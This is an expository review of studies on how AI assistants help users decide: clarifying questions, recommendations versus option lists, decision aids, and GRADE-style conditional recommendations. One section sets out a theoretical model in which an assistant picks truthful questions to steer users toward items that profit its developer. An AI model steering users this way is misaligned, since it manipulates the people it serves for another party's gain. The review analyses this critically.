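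The new assistant differed from the old one in its questions and its layout, so part of the preference may be for seeing the answer in its own column. The ratings measure how helpful the answers seemed, not whether they were medically correct.

### Questions before writing a document

Two experiments at the University of Hawaii tested having an assistant ask questions before a writing task. Tix and Binsted's *Better Results Through Ambiguity Resolution* reports the first, a small pilot. Eight people requested 14 short documents, and GPT-3.5 asked three questions about each request. It then wrote one version of each document using the answers and another using only the original request. Participants rated the two versions about equally.

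The participants' comments suggest why. Some questions were about the user's name or organization, which participants saw no benefit in typing early when they could fill in a blank later. The versions written without their answers also contained more ideas that participants hadn't thought of, while the other versions stayed close to what they had said.

Tix (2024), in *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models*, reports a larger experiment with prompts designed to produce more thought-provoking questions. The 65 participants requested 71 documents, from a letter recruiting parents for a school robotics club to a letter divorcing a cat. For 41 documents, they preferred the version that used their answers to the questions. They preferred the version written without those answers for 25 and had no preference for the other five.

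Participants could then revise either version with further instructions, and did so for 36 documents. After revision, they preferred the version based on their answers 18 times and the other version 13 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Several said the two versions had become more alike. Asking questions first may therefore lead to much the same document as correcting it afterwards, although 36 cases are too few to be sure. Some participants found revising frustrating because the model failed to make the changes they wanted.

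For the version that used the answers, Tix also instructed the model to write a high-quality document with "creative original insights". It didn't give that instruction for the version based on the user's request alone, so some of the initial preference may be due to the instruction and not to the answers.

In the survey at the end, 74% of the 65 participants agreed that answering the questions had made them think about their request in new ways, and 84% said they would answer questions if this led to better results. One said the questions would be valuable "even if I were still writing the letter myself". Most (59%) disagreed that it was annoying to answer questions after already explaining what they wanted. However, people entered another 14 requests and then abandoned the study, so the survey may have missed some of those who were most annoyed.

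Tix's (2024) dissertation, *Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience*, covers both experiments and concludes that people valued thought-provoking, open-ended questions more than simple requests for information. For the two jobs, "What would you do with an extra hour and a half at home?" is closer to an open-ended question, and "What is the name of the company?" is closer to a simple request for information.

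Participants also rated the questions in Zheng and colleagues' experiment highly, though these were not open-ended. The researchers had a model write 54 candidate questions and kept the 18 that two of the researchers judged most likely to bring out a preference that mattered to the recommendation. The value-of-information rule favors such questions over one about a company's name, which would rarely change a recommendation. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), which models the same tradeoff mathematically, penalizes questions because users don't like answering them. The Hawaii results suggest that this dislike varies a good deal with the question.

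### Whether answers reveal real priorities

People may enjoy a question and still answer it badly. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) used choices between lotteries for real money to test how well people can describe what they want.

First, 267 people chose between 13 pairs of lotteries. In one pair, they could take a guaranteed payment or an 80% chance of a larger one. Then, while able to see their earlier choices, they wrote instructions for an AI model that would choose for them. Finally, they chose between 13 new pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict these last choices, once from the person's earlier choices and once from their written instructions.

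It predicted 74% of the new choices correctly from the earlier choices and 71% from the written instructions. With no information about the person, it got 65% right, since most people avoid an obviously worse lottery. The earlier choices therefore improved accuracy by nine percentage points and the written instructions by six.

As few as two earlier choices could match the accuracy reached with the instructions, but only when the choices were difficult. When one lottery in each pair was plainly better, two choices raised accuracy only to 68%. Similarly, an assistant that asks users about their priorities learns very little from a question that nearly everyone answers the same way.

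Much of the difficulty seems to lie in writing the instructions. When Claude wrote instructions based on each person's choices, predictions from those instructions were 73% accurate. Claude's instructions averaged about 1,500 characters, while people's own averaged about 240. People also misjudged how well they had explained themselves. Ellis and Huang had them decide whether the AI model should use their choices or their instructions. Among those for whom one worked better, 56% picked it, which is not statistically different from chance.

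Choices had an average advantage of only three points, and instructions worked better for 28% of people. Lotteries also favor using past choices, because the new pairs closely resembled the old ones. Someone deciding between two jobs may have made only one or two similar decisions in their life.

The participants also wrote without help or questions from anyone, and a good question might have drawn out what they left unsaid. The experiment therefore shows more about which preferences people volunteer in a request than about how they would answer an assistant. It does suggest that an assistant could learn more by asking users to make a choice than by asking them to describe their preferences. Instead of asking how much free time matters, it could ask, "Would you drive an extra half hour each working day for $1,100 a year? What about $4,400?" Over 220 working days, those offers pay $10 and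 $40 an hour. Job A pays about $20 for each extra hour on the road, so a user who accepts the first offer should probably take job A, and one who refuses the second should probably take job B. The two-option questions about earbuds and locks worked partly like this, since each option came with a drawback.

An assistant that remembers past conversations may find that a user's statements and choices conflict. In the lottery experiment, when the model had both written instructions and past choices and they led to different predictions, Claude's predictions followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4's did 49% of the time. Which one an assistant should favor probably depends on the decision. For example, a user who always picked the higher salary but now says they want their evenings free may have changed their mind.

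### Steering by choice of question

Whoever chooses the questions also influences the decision. In an essay for Bocconi University, the economist Martino Banchio imagines someone who asks an assistant to recommend a restaurant. The assistant asks whether they want meat or fish, whether they prefer somewhere elegant or informal, and what their budget is. Each question is reasonable, but by the end the user feels that the assistant picked the restaurant. Banchio argues that this influence helps the user if the assistant is looking for the place they would like best, but that its developer might earn more from a restaurant that pays for advertising.

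The argument draws on a mathematical model in *Controlling the Conversation* (2026), by Banchio, Liu and Perlroth of Bocconi, Stanford and Reddit. In the model, the assistant knows how much each item would earn its developer but not how much the user would like it. Each question divides the remaining items into groups. The user can tell how much they would like each group on average, but not which items are good, and picks the group with the highest average. The questions continue until one item is left.

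Suppose a user would give a bistro 6 out of 10, a noodle bar 10 and a steakhouse 0. If the assistant asks, "Would you like the bistro, or something else?", the other two average 5, so the user takes the bistro. If it asks about the noodle bar first, the other two average 3, so the user takes the noodle bar. The assistant tells no lies either way, but the first question leads the user to a restaurant they rate four points lower.

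Even in the model, the assistant's power is limited. It could never steer this user to the steakhouse, because the user always picks a group at least as good as the average of the previous options and so can't end up with an item below the average of the whole list, which here is 5.3. The assistant also has to guess what the user likes. If it always recommends items in the same order, some users will reject the profitable ones and settle on the least profitable. Banchio and colleagues prove that by randomizing its recommendations, the assistant can guarantee its developer at least 1/(*n* − 1) of what the developer could earn if the assistant knew the user's tastes, where *n* is the number of items. With ten items, that is one ninth. When users can leave for another service, the best policy also includes showing them longer lists.

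Banchio and colleagues also show that users never regret picking one group over another. But users can miss a better option without regretting it. The user who took the bistro doesn't regret turning down a group that averaged 5, because they never learn that the noodle bar in it was a 10.

The model is theoretical and doesn't show that any assistant steers people this way. It also assumes that users know nothing about the individual items, whereas someone with two job offers knows both. With only two items, steering is impossible in the model because the only possible question is "A or B?" Showing every option before asking anything would also remove the problem in the restaurant example, since the user would see the noodle bar and choose it.

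Questions can still steer people who know their options, by directing their attention. A question about salary brings different things to mind than a question about bedtime stories. Zheng and colleagues found slight evidence of this, as participants who got questions agreed less strongly that they had many requirements and preferences to keep track of (an average of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.3 without questions). Participants' answers had three parts, but the assistant had raised only two.

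The same objection applies to other strategies, but a question at least lets the user see what the assistant considers important and reply that something else matters more. The objection is strongest in shopping, where users often don't know the options and the developer may profit from one of them.

### What questions cost the user

In these experiments, people put up with two to four questions without much complaint. None of the three research teams compared different numbers of questions on the same task, so their results can't show how many are too many. The participants had also set time aside for a study, whereas someone who wants a quick answer on the way to work may object to the first question.

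The type of answer probably matters as much as the number of questions. The participants who planned trips and chose earbuds only had to pick one of two options for each question, and few found it an effort. The Hawaii participants had to type their answers. In the pilot, whole sessions averaged about 17 minutes but ranged from 6 minutes for a haiku to 42 for the résumé of a long musical career, mostly because answers varied so much in length. Clicking an option is quicker than typing, but it limits users to priorities the assistant has thought of and gives them less room for the reflection that many of the Hawaii participants valued. A text box below the options would let users do either.

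A question can also save time later. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, participants who got questions spent 46 seconds less reading and evaluating each answer. The researchers started timing when the answer arrived, so this doesn't include the time spent on the questions. Two clicks could well take less than 46 seconds, which would make the whole exchange shorter. However, some of the time saved would otherwise have gone into checking the answer, so a shorter exchange isn't always better.

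Most of the people with unexplained symptoms were happy to wait for an answer, perhaps because they could see why the assistant needed to know more. People with other requests were less patient. Asking after a long answer avoids the wait, but many users then overlook the question. The two-column layout kept the question visible without delaying the answer. Zheng and colleagues always asked before answering, and they suggest that later studies vary the timing. They also cite work by Gyuyeon Jung and others in which clarifying questions raised users' trust and confidence but required more mental effort.

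Researchers have tested the option to skip a question even less. Participants in the everyday decisions and Hawaii experiments had to answer before continuing. Participants in the Google studies could ignore the questions, and in the second study nearly everyone did. A provisional answer makes skipping easy, but an explicit skip button would also let developers see which questions people consider not worth answering. An experiment can't measure this if everyone has to answer.

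## Experiments on giving people options, a recommendation, or both

An assistant that doesn't ask about priorities can either just describe both jobs or also recommend one. Psychologists have compared these two kinds of advice from human experts, and people mostly preferred a recommendation.

### Advisers who leave the choice to the client

Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig (2020), in *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees’ judgments of experts in medicine and in life*, ran six experiments with 3,867 people. In the first, 196 people in Chicago parks imagined having to choose between two medical procedures and asking their doctor what to do. The doctor always reminded them that the procedures had different risks and that either could turn out well. Half then read that the doctor told them which procedure to choose, and half read that the doctor left the choice to them.

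Kassirer and colleagues call advice that includes a recommendation paternalistic, but it is milder than what Emanuel and Emanuel meant by the word, because the doctor still describes both options and the patient still decides. In an example from the Kassirer paper's introduction, the doctor says that there is no objectively correct choice and adds, "if I were you, I would choose Treatment A." The experiments therefore compare presenting options and their tradeoffs with presenting the same information and then recommending one option. None tested a recommendation that left out the tradeoffs.

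Participants rated the adviser from 1 to 7. Later experiments repeated the comparison with other stories, including one about choosing between retirement plans and one about how to approach an important presentation at work. The table shows the average ratings.

| | Helpfulness: options only | Helpfulness: with recommendation | Competence: options only | Competence: with recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
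| Medical choice (196 people) | 4.04 | 4.58 | 4.68 | 5.08 |
| Medical, financial and work choices (451) | 4.25 | 5.26 | 5.24 | 5.55 |
| Medical choice, advice requested or volunteered (807) | 4.20 | 4.92 | 5.14 | 5.45 |
| Medical and financial choices, no extra guidance (part of 806) | 4.31 | 5.07 | 5.21 | 5.44 |
| Medical and financial choices, extra guidance (rest of 806) | 5.25 | 5.63 | 5.59 | 5.72 |

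The recommendation raised helpfulness by 0.3 to 0.75 standard deviations, a small to fairly large effect. The effect on competence was smaller, and it disappeared for the work presentation, where the adviser was a senior colleague. Participants who got a recommendation also said they were more likely to return to the adviser and felt more confident about making the decision.

Kassirer and colleagues suggest that people torn between two options want someone else to choose for them, and that when an expert won't, they look for a reason. They may conclude that the expert doesn't know enough to choose, or knows which option is better and won't tell them. The actual reason, that neither option is objectively better, may be hard to accept from someone they went to for an answer.

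The results didn't support some other explanations for this preference. Participants also preferred a recommendation when the story didn't mention any request, so they weren't just annoyed that the doctor had ignored one. Nor did they think a doctor who made a recommendation was less ethical. When they saw both kinds of doctor side by side, 67.5% picked the one who made a recommendation. However, when participants read about only one doctor, 78% were still willing to be treated by the one who left the choice to them, compared with 89% for the one who made a recommendation.

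The last two rows of the table come from an experiment that tested a better way of leaving the choice to the client. Some participants read about an adviser who also took them through cases like their own and described what past clients had chosen. This guidance raised every rating, with or without a recommendation. It halved the gap in helpfulness between advisers who gave a recommendation and those who didn't, from 0.76 points to 0.38, and the remaining gap in competence could be due to chance. An adviser who gave guidance but no recommendation scored 5.25 for helpfulness, slightly more than one who gave a recommendation but no guidance (5.07).

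An assistant could similarly explain what kind of person tends to be happy with each job. The list of options would then be close to a conditional recommendation, and these ratings suggest users would find it about as helpful as being told which job to take.

### Liking a recommendation and benefiting from it

These ratings measure satisfaction and don't show that anyone chose better. In the first experiment, people preferred to receive a recommendation even though Kassirer and colleagues picked the recommended procedure at random, regardless of which one suited them.

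Participants also tended to follow the recommendation. In the experiment with extra guidance, about 92% of those who got one said they would choose the recommended option. Suppose an assistant recommended job A to everyone and users followed its advice at the same rate. Even if the 8% who chose differently were all time-minded, about three quarters of the time-minded users in the invented example would take the wrong job. Real users might be harder to sway, since they know far more about their own jobs than participants knew about two unnamed procedures.

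The decisions in these five experiments were meant to feel difficult, but in the sixth, difficulty varied. In that experiment, 805 people chose between two raffles in which they could win up to $10 or lose a few cents. They saw some of the possible prizes, rated how hard they found the choice, and then got advice from a fictional "raffle expert". The expert told some of them, "You should really choose whichever raffle you're more comfortable with." The expert told the others to consider their comfort too, but added, "I think you should choose Raffle A", or B. Participants could then pay the expert up to ten cents.

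On average, the recommendation made no difference to the expert's ratings or pay, but its effect depended on how hard the choice felt. The fitted regression implies that people who found the choice as hard as possible paid about one cent more to an expert who made a recommendation, and people who found it very easy paid about 0.9 cents less. The evidence for this pattern is modest. It was statistically significant for three of the four measures, two of them narrowly, but not for helpfulness.

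As the choice got harder, ratings of the expert who didn't make a recommendation fell, while ratings of the expert who did barely changed. Recommending is therefore safer for an adviser who wants to please clients and can't tell how torn they are. An assistant can sometimes tell from the wording of a request. A user who writes "I've gone back and forth on this for weeks" probably wants a recommendation more than one who asks what to compare before deciding.

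Experts don't always predict these reactions. When Kassirer and colleagues asked 127 physicians which approach patients would prefer, the physicians split almost evenly. Of 38 financial advisers, 82% expected clients to find them more competent if they made a recommendation, and 97% expected clients to be more likely to return. Developers of an AI assistant might be as wrong about which replies users find helpful as the physicians were about what patients prefer.

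### Recommendations from an AI

Wiesenfeld and Nov (2026), in *Autonomy or Guidance*, found that members of the public wanted information and a recommendation from a human expert, but only information from an AI. Participants were asked about four designs for advice, in a health scenario and a finance scenario. "Complete agency" gives only information, and "guided agency" adds a recommendation. The other two designs came from moral arguments that put good outcomes first. Participants consistently rejected designs that restricted their autonomy.

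The result for human experts agrees with Kassirer and colleagues, since people in each study wanted both options and a recommendation. The two results conflict only if people want the same thing from an AI as from a doctor.

The subject of the advice probably doesn't explain the difference, because both studies covered health and finance. In Kassirer and colleagues' experiments, a recommendation raised helpfulness by 1.07 points for the medical choice and 1.17 for the financial one. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes research in which people preferred human experts to AI more strongly for health than for finance. This could strengthen people's wish for bare information from an AI about health, but it wouldn't create that wish.

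Alternatively, people may want one thing when they imagine an adviser and like another when they get advice. Kassirer and colleagues' participants read specific advice and rated the person who gave it, whereas Wiesenfeld and Nov's participants judged designs. Wiesenfeld and Nov raise this problem themselves in a passage quoted in the blog post *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI*. They point out that many people who say they want to keep control still use AI agents that make decisions for them. Similarly, in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants preferred advisers whose reasons matched their values, but this preference weakened when they chose an adviser for new tasks.

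This can't be the whole explanation, because Wiesenfeld and Nov asked about human and AI advisers in the same way and got different answers. If stating a wish in advance made everyone ask for bare information, participants would have asked for it from human experts too. The method could account for the clash only if people are worse at predicting what they want from an AI than from a doctor. That is possible, since most people have seen many more doctors than AI advisers.

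Whether the adviser is a human or an AI is therefore the most likely explanation, though it isn't clear what about an AI makes the difference. People may doubt its competence. MIT Sloan reports three experiments in which most people preferred a human adviser when both seemed equally competent, but preferred the AI when the researchers described it as more competent. They also preferred the AI when the client would have to reveal something embarrassing, such as debts from frivolous spending. If doubts about competence are the reason, people may want more recommendations from AI as they come to trust its judgment.

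People may also assume that a doctor who doesn't recommend anything is holding back an opinion, but see an AI's list of options as a complete answer. None of these studies tested this directly.

*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) suggests that the label matters less once people can read the advice. Its participants ranked three pieces of financial advice written in the style of an expert, an AI and an online community. Without labels, 48% ranked the expert style first and 21% the AI style, and labels had no clear effect on the ranking. People might welcome an AI's recommendation if it read like an expert's. However, the experiment didn't vary whether the advice included a recommendation, so it doesn't show whether people want an AI to make one.

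A more direct test would show people a reply to a request like the one about the two jobs, with or without a recommendation, and tell them it came from an AI or a career adviser. If people rated the AI's reply higher with a recommendation, Wiesenfeld and Nov's result would reflect what people expect to want rather than what they like. If they rated it lower, an assistant that only lists options would be giving users what they like.

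### Giving up control for a better result

People who want control over a decision may still give it up if they get enough in return. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, tested this in three experiments with about 210 people each. In the first, participants imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income and rated how strongly they preferred an algorithm or a human expert to handle the investment. Each adviser either gave the participant the final say or invested the money automatically, with an expected return of 3% or 21%.

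The return accounted for 20% to 26% of the variation in preferences, depending on which adviser offered it, while control accounted for only 1% to 2%. When Schaap and colleagues repeated the experiment and gave each participant a real £1 to invest, the return mattered about as much as before, and control had no detectable effect. Participants did not prefer the human by default in either experiment.

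The third experiment was about dating. An algorithm or a human matchmaker, with a stated accuracy of 75% or 95%, picked a date for the participant. Some participants could refuse the match and others couldn't. This time, control accounted for 13% to 15% of the variation and accuracy for 8% to 10%. Participants also slightly preferred the human matchmaker.

Control may be valuable mainly when the user knows something the adviser doesn't, which would explain the difference between money and dating. In the investment experiments, participants had already seen the expected returns and had little to add. Someone choosing a partner can judge things that an accuracy figure doesn't capture. The job request combines both situations, because most users would happily let an assistant calculate their take-home pay but not decide how much an evening at home is worth.

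These experiments varied who makes the decision, which is a bigger difference than any between the four strategies. An assistant that recommends job A still leaves the user free to take job B. The results are more relevant to assistants that can act for the user, for example by accepting a job offer. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 American adults on 45 possible uses of AI agents, found that people often wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept some involvement or the final say. How much they wanted to hand over varied a lot between areas of life, and was lower where they expected automation to make a task less fulfilling.

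People may get worse results by keeping the control they want. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants negotiated with the help of an AI that acted as their adviser, their coach or a delegate. The delegate produced the best results overall, but participants clearly favored the adviser when asked which they would use next time. Control wasn't the adviser's only attraction, since the coach also left participants in control and they showed no such preference for it. Many who chose the adviser said it was effective or easy to use.

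### Patient decision aids

Medicine has much more evidence on presenting options with their tradeoffs than AI research does. Researchers have spent decades testing patient decision aids, tools that explain the treatments for a condition and help patients consider which benefits and harms matter most to them. *Exploring Values Clarification and Health-Literate Design in Patient Decision Aids* (Ayre, Jenkins and colleagues, 2025) cites a systematic review of 209 trials across various health conditions. On average, patients who used a decision aid knew more about the treatments, felt less uninformed and had a clearer sense of their own priorities.

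Patients can understand their options and feel clear about them, yet still choose one that doesn't match their values. Many decision aids therefore include a values-clarification exercise, which is meant to help patients choose one that does. According to Ayre and colleagues, recent evidence shows that two of the most common exercises, considering pros and cons and rating the importance of different values, don't achieve this. Exercises that tell patients whether their choice matches their stated values may work better.

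This is a problem for an assistant that only lists options, because a list with tradeoffs is much like an exercise in pros and cons. Rating each value separately has a weakness too, because a user could give both money and free time nine out of ten and be no closer to choosing a job.

Ayre and colleagues built an aid with explicit feedback for people with sciatica, a pain that runs down the leg, often because of a damaged disc in the lower back. Surgery probably relieves the pain sooner, but in the long run patients do about as well with medicines or physical therapy. The choice therefore depends on how a patient weighs earlier relief against the drawbacks of an operation. The exercise comes after an explanation of both options and four stories about patients who decided differently. It works like this:

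1. The patient moves a slider for each consideration. For pain, one end means that it is manageable, which favors trying other treatments first, and the other end means that it isn't, which favors surgery.
2. The patient can reword any consideration or add reasons of their own.
3. A bar chart sorts the considerations as the patient answers, with the strongest at the top. If they lean towards one treatment overall, its name appears in darker text.
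4. The patient chooses a treatment.
5. The chart reappears with a sentence about whether the choice matches the patient's answers.

The exercise combines several strategies an assistant could use. The sliders are clarifying questions that include the tradeoffs, and the darker text is a kind of recommendation based on what the patient has just said. None of the replies to the job request has an equivalent of the last step. An assistant could add it after the user decides: "You said your evenings matter more to you than the money, and job B fits that better. Is there another reason you prefer job A?"

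The final question in that reply matters because a mismatch doesn't always mean the user has made a mistake. The exercise includes only the considerations on the screen, and a user may have a good reason they haven't mentioned, such as a friend who works at company A. The sciatica aid partly addresses this by letting patients add reasons.

Ayre and colleagues interviewed 20 patients and 20 clinicians as they looked through the aid. Many felt it made clear that the decision was personal. One patient liked how it helped people realize that "there isn't only one way to go about things". These interviews show how people reacted to the design, but not whether it led anyone to a better choice. Testing that would take a trial comparing the same aid with and without the feedback.

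Patients also usually see a doctor when they use a decision aid. The sciatica aid, for example, has separate parts for before, during and after a visit to a surgeon, and suggests questions to ask. Many patients in the 209 trials probably discussed their options with a clinician who could recommend one. The trials therefore don't show that a list of options works well on its own, and an assistant's user may get only the list.

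### Feedback on the user's own plan

In the sciatica exercise, the patient decides before receiving comments on the decision. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar order with an AI assistant for investors. Their 21 participants, mostly experienced, built a portfolio from 31 funds on a simulated trading platform. After a first round without help, each participant used two assistants based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one per round, in random order.

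When participants pressed a button, RecommendAI suggested funds to buy or sell. ExtendAI first asked participants to write down what they planned to do and why. It then returned their text with comments inserted in bold, pointing out risks or overlaps they might have missed. The researchers told it not to recommend particular funds, but it occasionally mentioned some as possible alternatives.

| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
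|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Mental effort (out of 100) | 52.5 | 57 |
| Increase in number of countries in the portfolio | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Felt confident in their decisions | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the results | 43% | 67% |
| Said it gave them new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Found it helpful | 71% | 81% |

People took about twice as long with ExtendAI and spent nearly all the extra time writing the plan. Their portfolios became slightly better spread across countries with ExtendAI and across industries with RecommendAI. With 21 people, none of these differences is reliable, and Reicherts and colleagues didn't test them statistically.

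The largest contrast is between confidence and later satisfaction. With RecommendAI, 18 of the 21 participants felt confident before they saw how their funds performed, but only nine were satisfied afterwards. With ExtendAI, both numbers were 14. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that people relied too much on the recommendations, or that they didn't feel the decisions were their own and blamed the assistant for bad results. One participant said they followed RecommendAI "without thinking too much about it". Even so, 86% said they would use something like RecommendAI in real life, compared with 76% for ExtendAI.

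Eleven participants preferred RecommendAI and ten preferred ExtendAI. Those who liked RecommendAI found it quicker and easier to act on. Those who liked ExtendAI felt it left them room to think, and some found its comments easier to check because they already knew the reasoning it was commenting on. The split suggests neither approach would suit everyone, even among people with similar experience making the same decision.

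Participants who were still making up their minds said they learned from ExtendAI's comments, while those who had worked out a detailed plan often dismissed the comments or looked for parts that agreed with their plan. One warned that an assistant's agreement could make him overconfident. A user who asks about two jobs before forming an opinion may get more from this kind of feedback than one who has already decided and wants approval.

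The experiment provides little evidence about whether ExtendAI helps people act on their own values. Participants built a portfolio for an imaginary, rather cautious 40-year-old who wanted to spread the risk, so the priorities were fixed in advance. Each assistant also replied only once per round, so participants couldn't ask RecommendAI for its reasons or ask ExtendAI what to buy, as they could have with a chat assistant.

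### Building the options on the spot

The research team that developed the sciatica aid knew in advance which decision patients would face. The team drew on systematic reviews, consulted a group of 16 patients and clinicians, and revised the aid over seven rounds of interviews. An assistant that gets the job request has to work out the options, facts and relevant considerations in seconds, and nobody checks its answer before the user reads it.

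*An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong. Juvenile idiopathic arthritis is a long-term inflammation of the joints that begins before age 16. Choosing a treatment is difficult because the guidelines leave many questions open and the drugs have different burdens and side effects. The researchers used OpenAI's o3 model to build an aid that suggested treatments based on a patient's history and answers to a questionnaire about preferences. Three specialists graded its output for ten anonymized cases.

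| | Ratings of acceptable or better |
|---|---|
| Safety | 97% |
| Acknowledgment of the patient's preferences | 97% |
| Suitability of the treatment | 70% |
| Factual consistency | 60% |

The aid was much better at acknowledging preferences than at getting the facts right. In three of the five lowest-rated cases, it recommended methotrexate to patients who had already taken it. The specialists objected that the aid had overestimated methotrexate, which had worked for these patients only in combination with other drugs. In the other two cases, the aid suggested stronger treatment when the specialists would have waited. All five answers still got acceptable average scores for acknowledging preferences. A user could easily mistake such an answer for a good one, much as participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment accepted errors in the parts of an answer that the assistant had asked them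 about.

The 60% figure is uncertain, because the specialists gave the same rating for factual consistency in only a third of cases. They disagreed even more about treatment, as no two recommended the same one in more than one of the ten cases. The aid's recommendation matched each specialist's in one case. Some of this disagreement may be reasonable, since several treatments can be acceptable for the same patient, but it left no agreed set of right answers to compare with the aid's. GPT-5, which Barbaric and colleagues used as an additional grader, gave higher average scores than the specialists on all four measures, so a developer who relied on automatic grading might overestimate the quality of such an aid.

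The researchers also asked 34 patients what they thought of it. Patients liked it mainly as a way to prepare for appointments, since several said they found it hard to speak up in front of their doctors. One said the questionnaire was "prompting reflection" on things they hadn't been thinking about. Patients were less sure about using it to decide, and 52% answered "maybe" when asked whether it would help them choose a medicine. They expected their doctor to make the final decision on any suggestion.

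Some of what works in a prepared aid should transfer to a general assistant. Without knowing the decision in advance, an assistant can ask users to weigh each consideration, let them add their own, and tell them whether their choice fits their answers. It may even do this better than a prepared aid, because it can use the user's own circumstances. For example, it can calculate that job A pays about $20 for each extra hour of travel, which a printed leaflet about choosing a job couldn't include.

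The gains in knowledge are less certain to carry over to an assistant's lists. Patients learn from a decision aid because its developers have checked the evidence, but a user who reads a list with a wrong tax figure learns something false. A list made on the spot can also leave out an option. For example, neither the user nor the assistant may think of asking employer A for two days a week at home, which could be better than both offers as they stand. Developers of a decision aid have months to notice such gaps, and have patients and clinicians to point them out.

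It is also unclear how often people would choose well from an assistant's list, and none of the experiments with AI assistants described here measured this. In the invented example, a list beats a plain recommendation only if more than about 61% of users pick the job that suits them. Researchers could estimate that share by recording what people want from a job over several weeks, then showing them an assistant's list and checking whether their choice matches those preferences. They could also test whether feedback like that in the sciatica exercise raises the share, and whether users find it worth the extra time.

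## Tests of conditional recommendations and stated value assumptions

An assistant that only lists options leaves the user to do all the weighing. It can do part of the weighing by making a conditional recommendation or one that states the values it assumes. Medical guideline panels make both kinds of recommendation and have detailed rules for doing so.

### Strong and weak recommendations in medicine

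Many guideline panels follow GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system for rating medical evidence and recommendations. In *GRADE guidelines*, Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues (2013) explain that a panel makes a strong recommendation when it believes all or almost all informed people would follow it. Their example is taking folate before and during pregnancy, which is cheap, has no proven harms and prevents severe birth defects. A panel makes a weak, or conditional, recommendation when it believes most informed people would follow it but a substantial number wouldn't. For instance, most women with early breast cancer would choose chemotherapy, but some would refuse because they don't think the small possible gain in survival is worth the side effects.

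By this standard, "take job B" would be a strong recommendation if job A left the user only $500 a year better off. "Take job A" would be a weak recommendation in the invented example where 70% of users care mostly about pay.

GRADE's conditional recommendation names one treatment, often after "we suggest" instead of "we recommend", and any conditions come separately. Readers may mistake it for advice of the form "if you care most about X, choose A". The older name, "weak recommendation", avoids that confusion, but readers may think the evidence is weak or that they can ignore the advice. GIN's *Strength of the recommendation*, a guide for guideline writers, cites research by Fearns and colleagues in which members of the public reacted strongly and negatively to weak recommendations. Kassirer and colleagues' participants also responded unfavourably to advisers who left the choice to them.

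Clinicians can use the strength of a recommendation to decide how to spend their time. After a strong one, they can spend less time on the decision and more on helping the patient carry it out. After a weak one, Andrews and colleagues want them to check that the patient understands the consequences of each choice, perhaps with a decision aid, so that the choice reflects the patient's values. Health authorities can also judge a hospital by how many patients receive a strongly recommended treatment. If the recommendation is weak, they should judge the hospital only by whether staff informed patients properly and helped them decide.

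An assistant could likewise give a plain recommendation when nearly every informed user would agree with it, and use one of the other strategies when many wouldn't. The second case is more common in medicine. According to *Personalised decision-making in hepatocellular carcinoma*, an article on liver cancer, most GRADE recommendations are conditional.

Recommendations can be conditional for different reasons. *EHS Guidelines on the Management of Primary Ventral and Incisional Hernias* lists three common ones: uncertain evidence, a close balance of benefits and harms, and differences in what patients want. Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*, tell panels to make almost every recommendation conditional when the evidence is of low certainty. The label alone therefore doesn't show whether the choice depends on the patient's preferences or whether nobody knows which treatment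 works better.

### Stating the values behind a recommendation

Under GRADE, panels should also state the values that their recommendations depend on. Andrews and colleagues show why with two panels that worked on the same set of guidelines and used the same trial comparing clopidogrel with aspirin. The stroke panel recommended clopidogrel, explaining that it put a high value on a small reduction in strokes and a low value on saving money. The panel on diseased arteries elsewhere in the body recommended aspirin because it put a high value on avoiding large costs for a small benefit. Both recommendations were appropriate given those values, but without the explanations, a reader would probably have concluded that one panel had misread the trial.

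A panel can also state what it believes patients value. One panel on blood clots in pregnancy assumed that most women would accept the pain, cost and inconvenience of heparin to avoid even a small risk that warfarin would cause a minor abnormality in their child. Researchers can test this assumption by asking pregnant women. An assistant that writes "I'm assuming the money matters more to you" is also guessing at someone's priorities, and the user can correct it immediately.

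Andrews and colleagues recommend putting the statement of values beside the recommendation when the choice depends heavily on values, because readers may miss it in the surrounding text. They also describe how UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, words its recommendation for achalasia, a disorder that makes swallowing difficult. UpToDate suggests keyhole surgery for most healthy patients, then adds that some "can reasonably choose" to have the esophagus stretched with a balloon instead. These are patients who want to avoid surgery and the acid reflux that often follows it, and who accept a higher chance that the treatment will fail or the problem will return.

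This form combines a recommendation for most people with a condition for the rest. Applied to the two jobs, it might read:

> I recommend job A. If you would rather have an extra hour and a half at home each workday and can accept about $6,600 less a year, job B is a reasonable choice.

The reply is only slightly longer than a recommendation with a stated value assumption, and it includes a next step for users who disagree. It also states what they would give up, which the phrase "if you care most about free time" leaves out.

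### Turning a tradeoff into a condition

The recommendation "If you care most about free time, choose job B" is also hard to apply. A parent may care most about evenings at home and still need job A to pay the mortgage. The useful comparison is between how much more job A pays and how much more free time job B allows.

If an hour at home is worth *v* dollars to the user, job A's advantage is 6,600 − 330*v* dollars a year. It falls to zero when *v* is 20, so the condition becomes "choose job B if an hour at home is worth more than $20 to you". When two options differ in two ways, the threshold is what the user gains from one option divided by what they give up for it.

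A threshold is only as accurate as the facts it depends on. GRADEpro's *GRADE Handbook* illustrates this with an imaginary drug that prevents strokes in about 1.3% of patients, with a plausible range of 0.6% to 2%. If the drug is cheap and has no serious side effects, a panel might recommend it for a benefit of 0.5% or more, and the whole range is above that threshold. If the drug is toxic, the panel might require at least 1%. The best estimate still meets that threshold, but the bottom of the range doesn't, so the panel should have less confidence in the evidence for its recommendation.

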